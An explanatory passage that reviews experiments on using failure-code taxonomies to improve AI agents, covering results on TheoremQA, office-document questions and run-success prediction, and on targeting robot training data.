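The codes may not be the reason the systems were better. In the olympiad experiment, the free-form comments covered only the previous version's score, while the coded diagnoses also included evidence from failed runs. When Cemri and colleagues presented the same evidence in three forms on TheoremQA, a set of university-level mathematics problems, accuracy was 56.7% with codes or raw excerpts and 61.1% with a prose summary. These differences were within the variation between runs. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from creating a set of codes once and reusing it, not from the format.

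In another of their experiments, an agent reviewed its own work on questions about office documents, with or without a list of failure codes. It solved 69 of 133 questions with the list and 59 without it. It solved 20 questions only with the list and 10 only without it, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10).

Checking a run against a list of codes can also make a model's judgments worse. Cemri and colleagues had models predict whether a run had succeeded. When the models had to check every code before answering, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successful and failed runs) fell by 13 to 24 percentage points on TheoremQA. The models found real flaws in successful runs and wrongly predicted that those runs had failed.

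The largest benefit comes from robotics. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) used failure categories to decide where an indoor navigation robot needed more training data, such as near featureless walls and thin objects. After training on 40,000 additional samples from such places, the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. With the same number of samples collected uniformly, it fell only to 34%. However, featureless walls are easier to find than new questions that a language model will misinterpret in a particular way.
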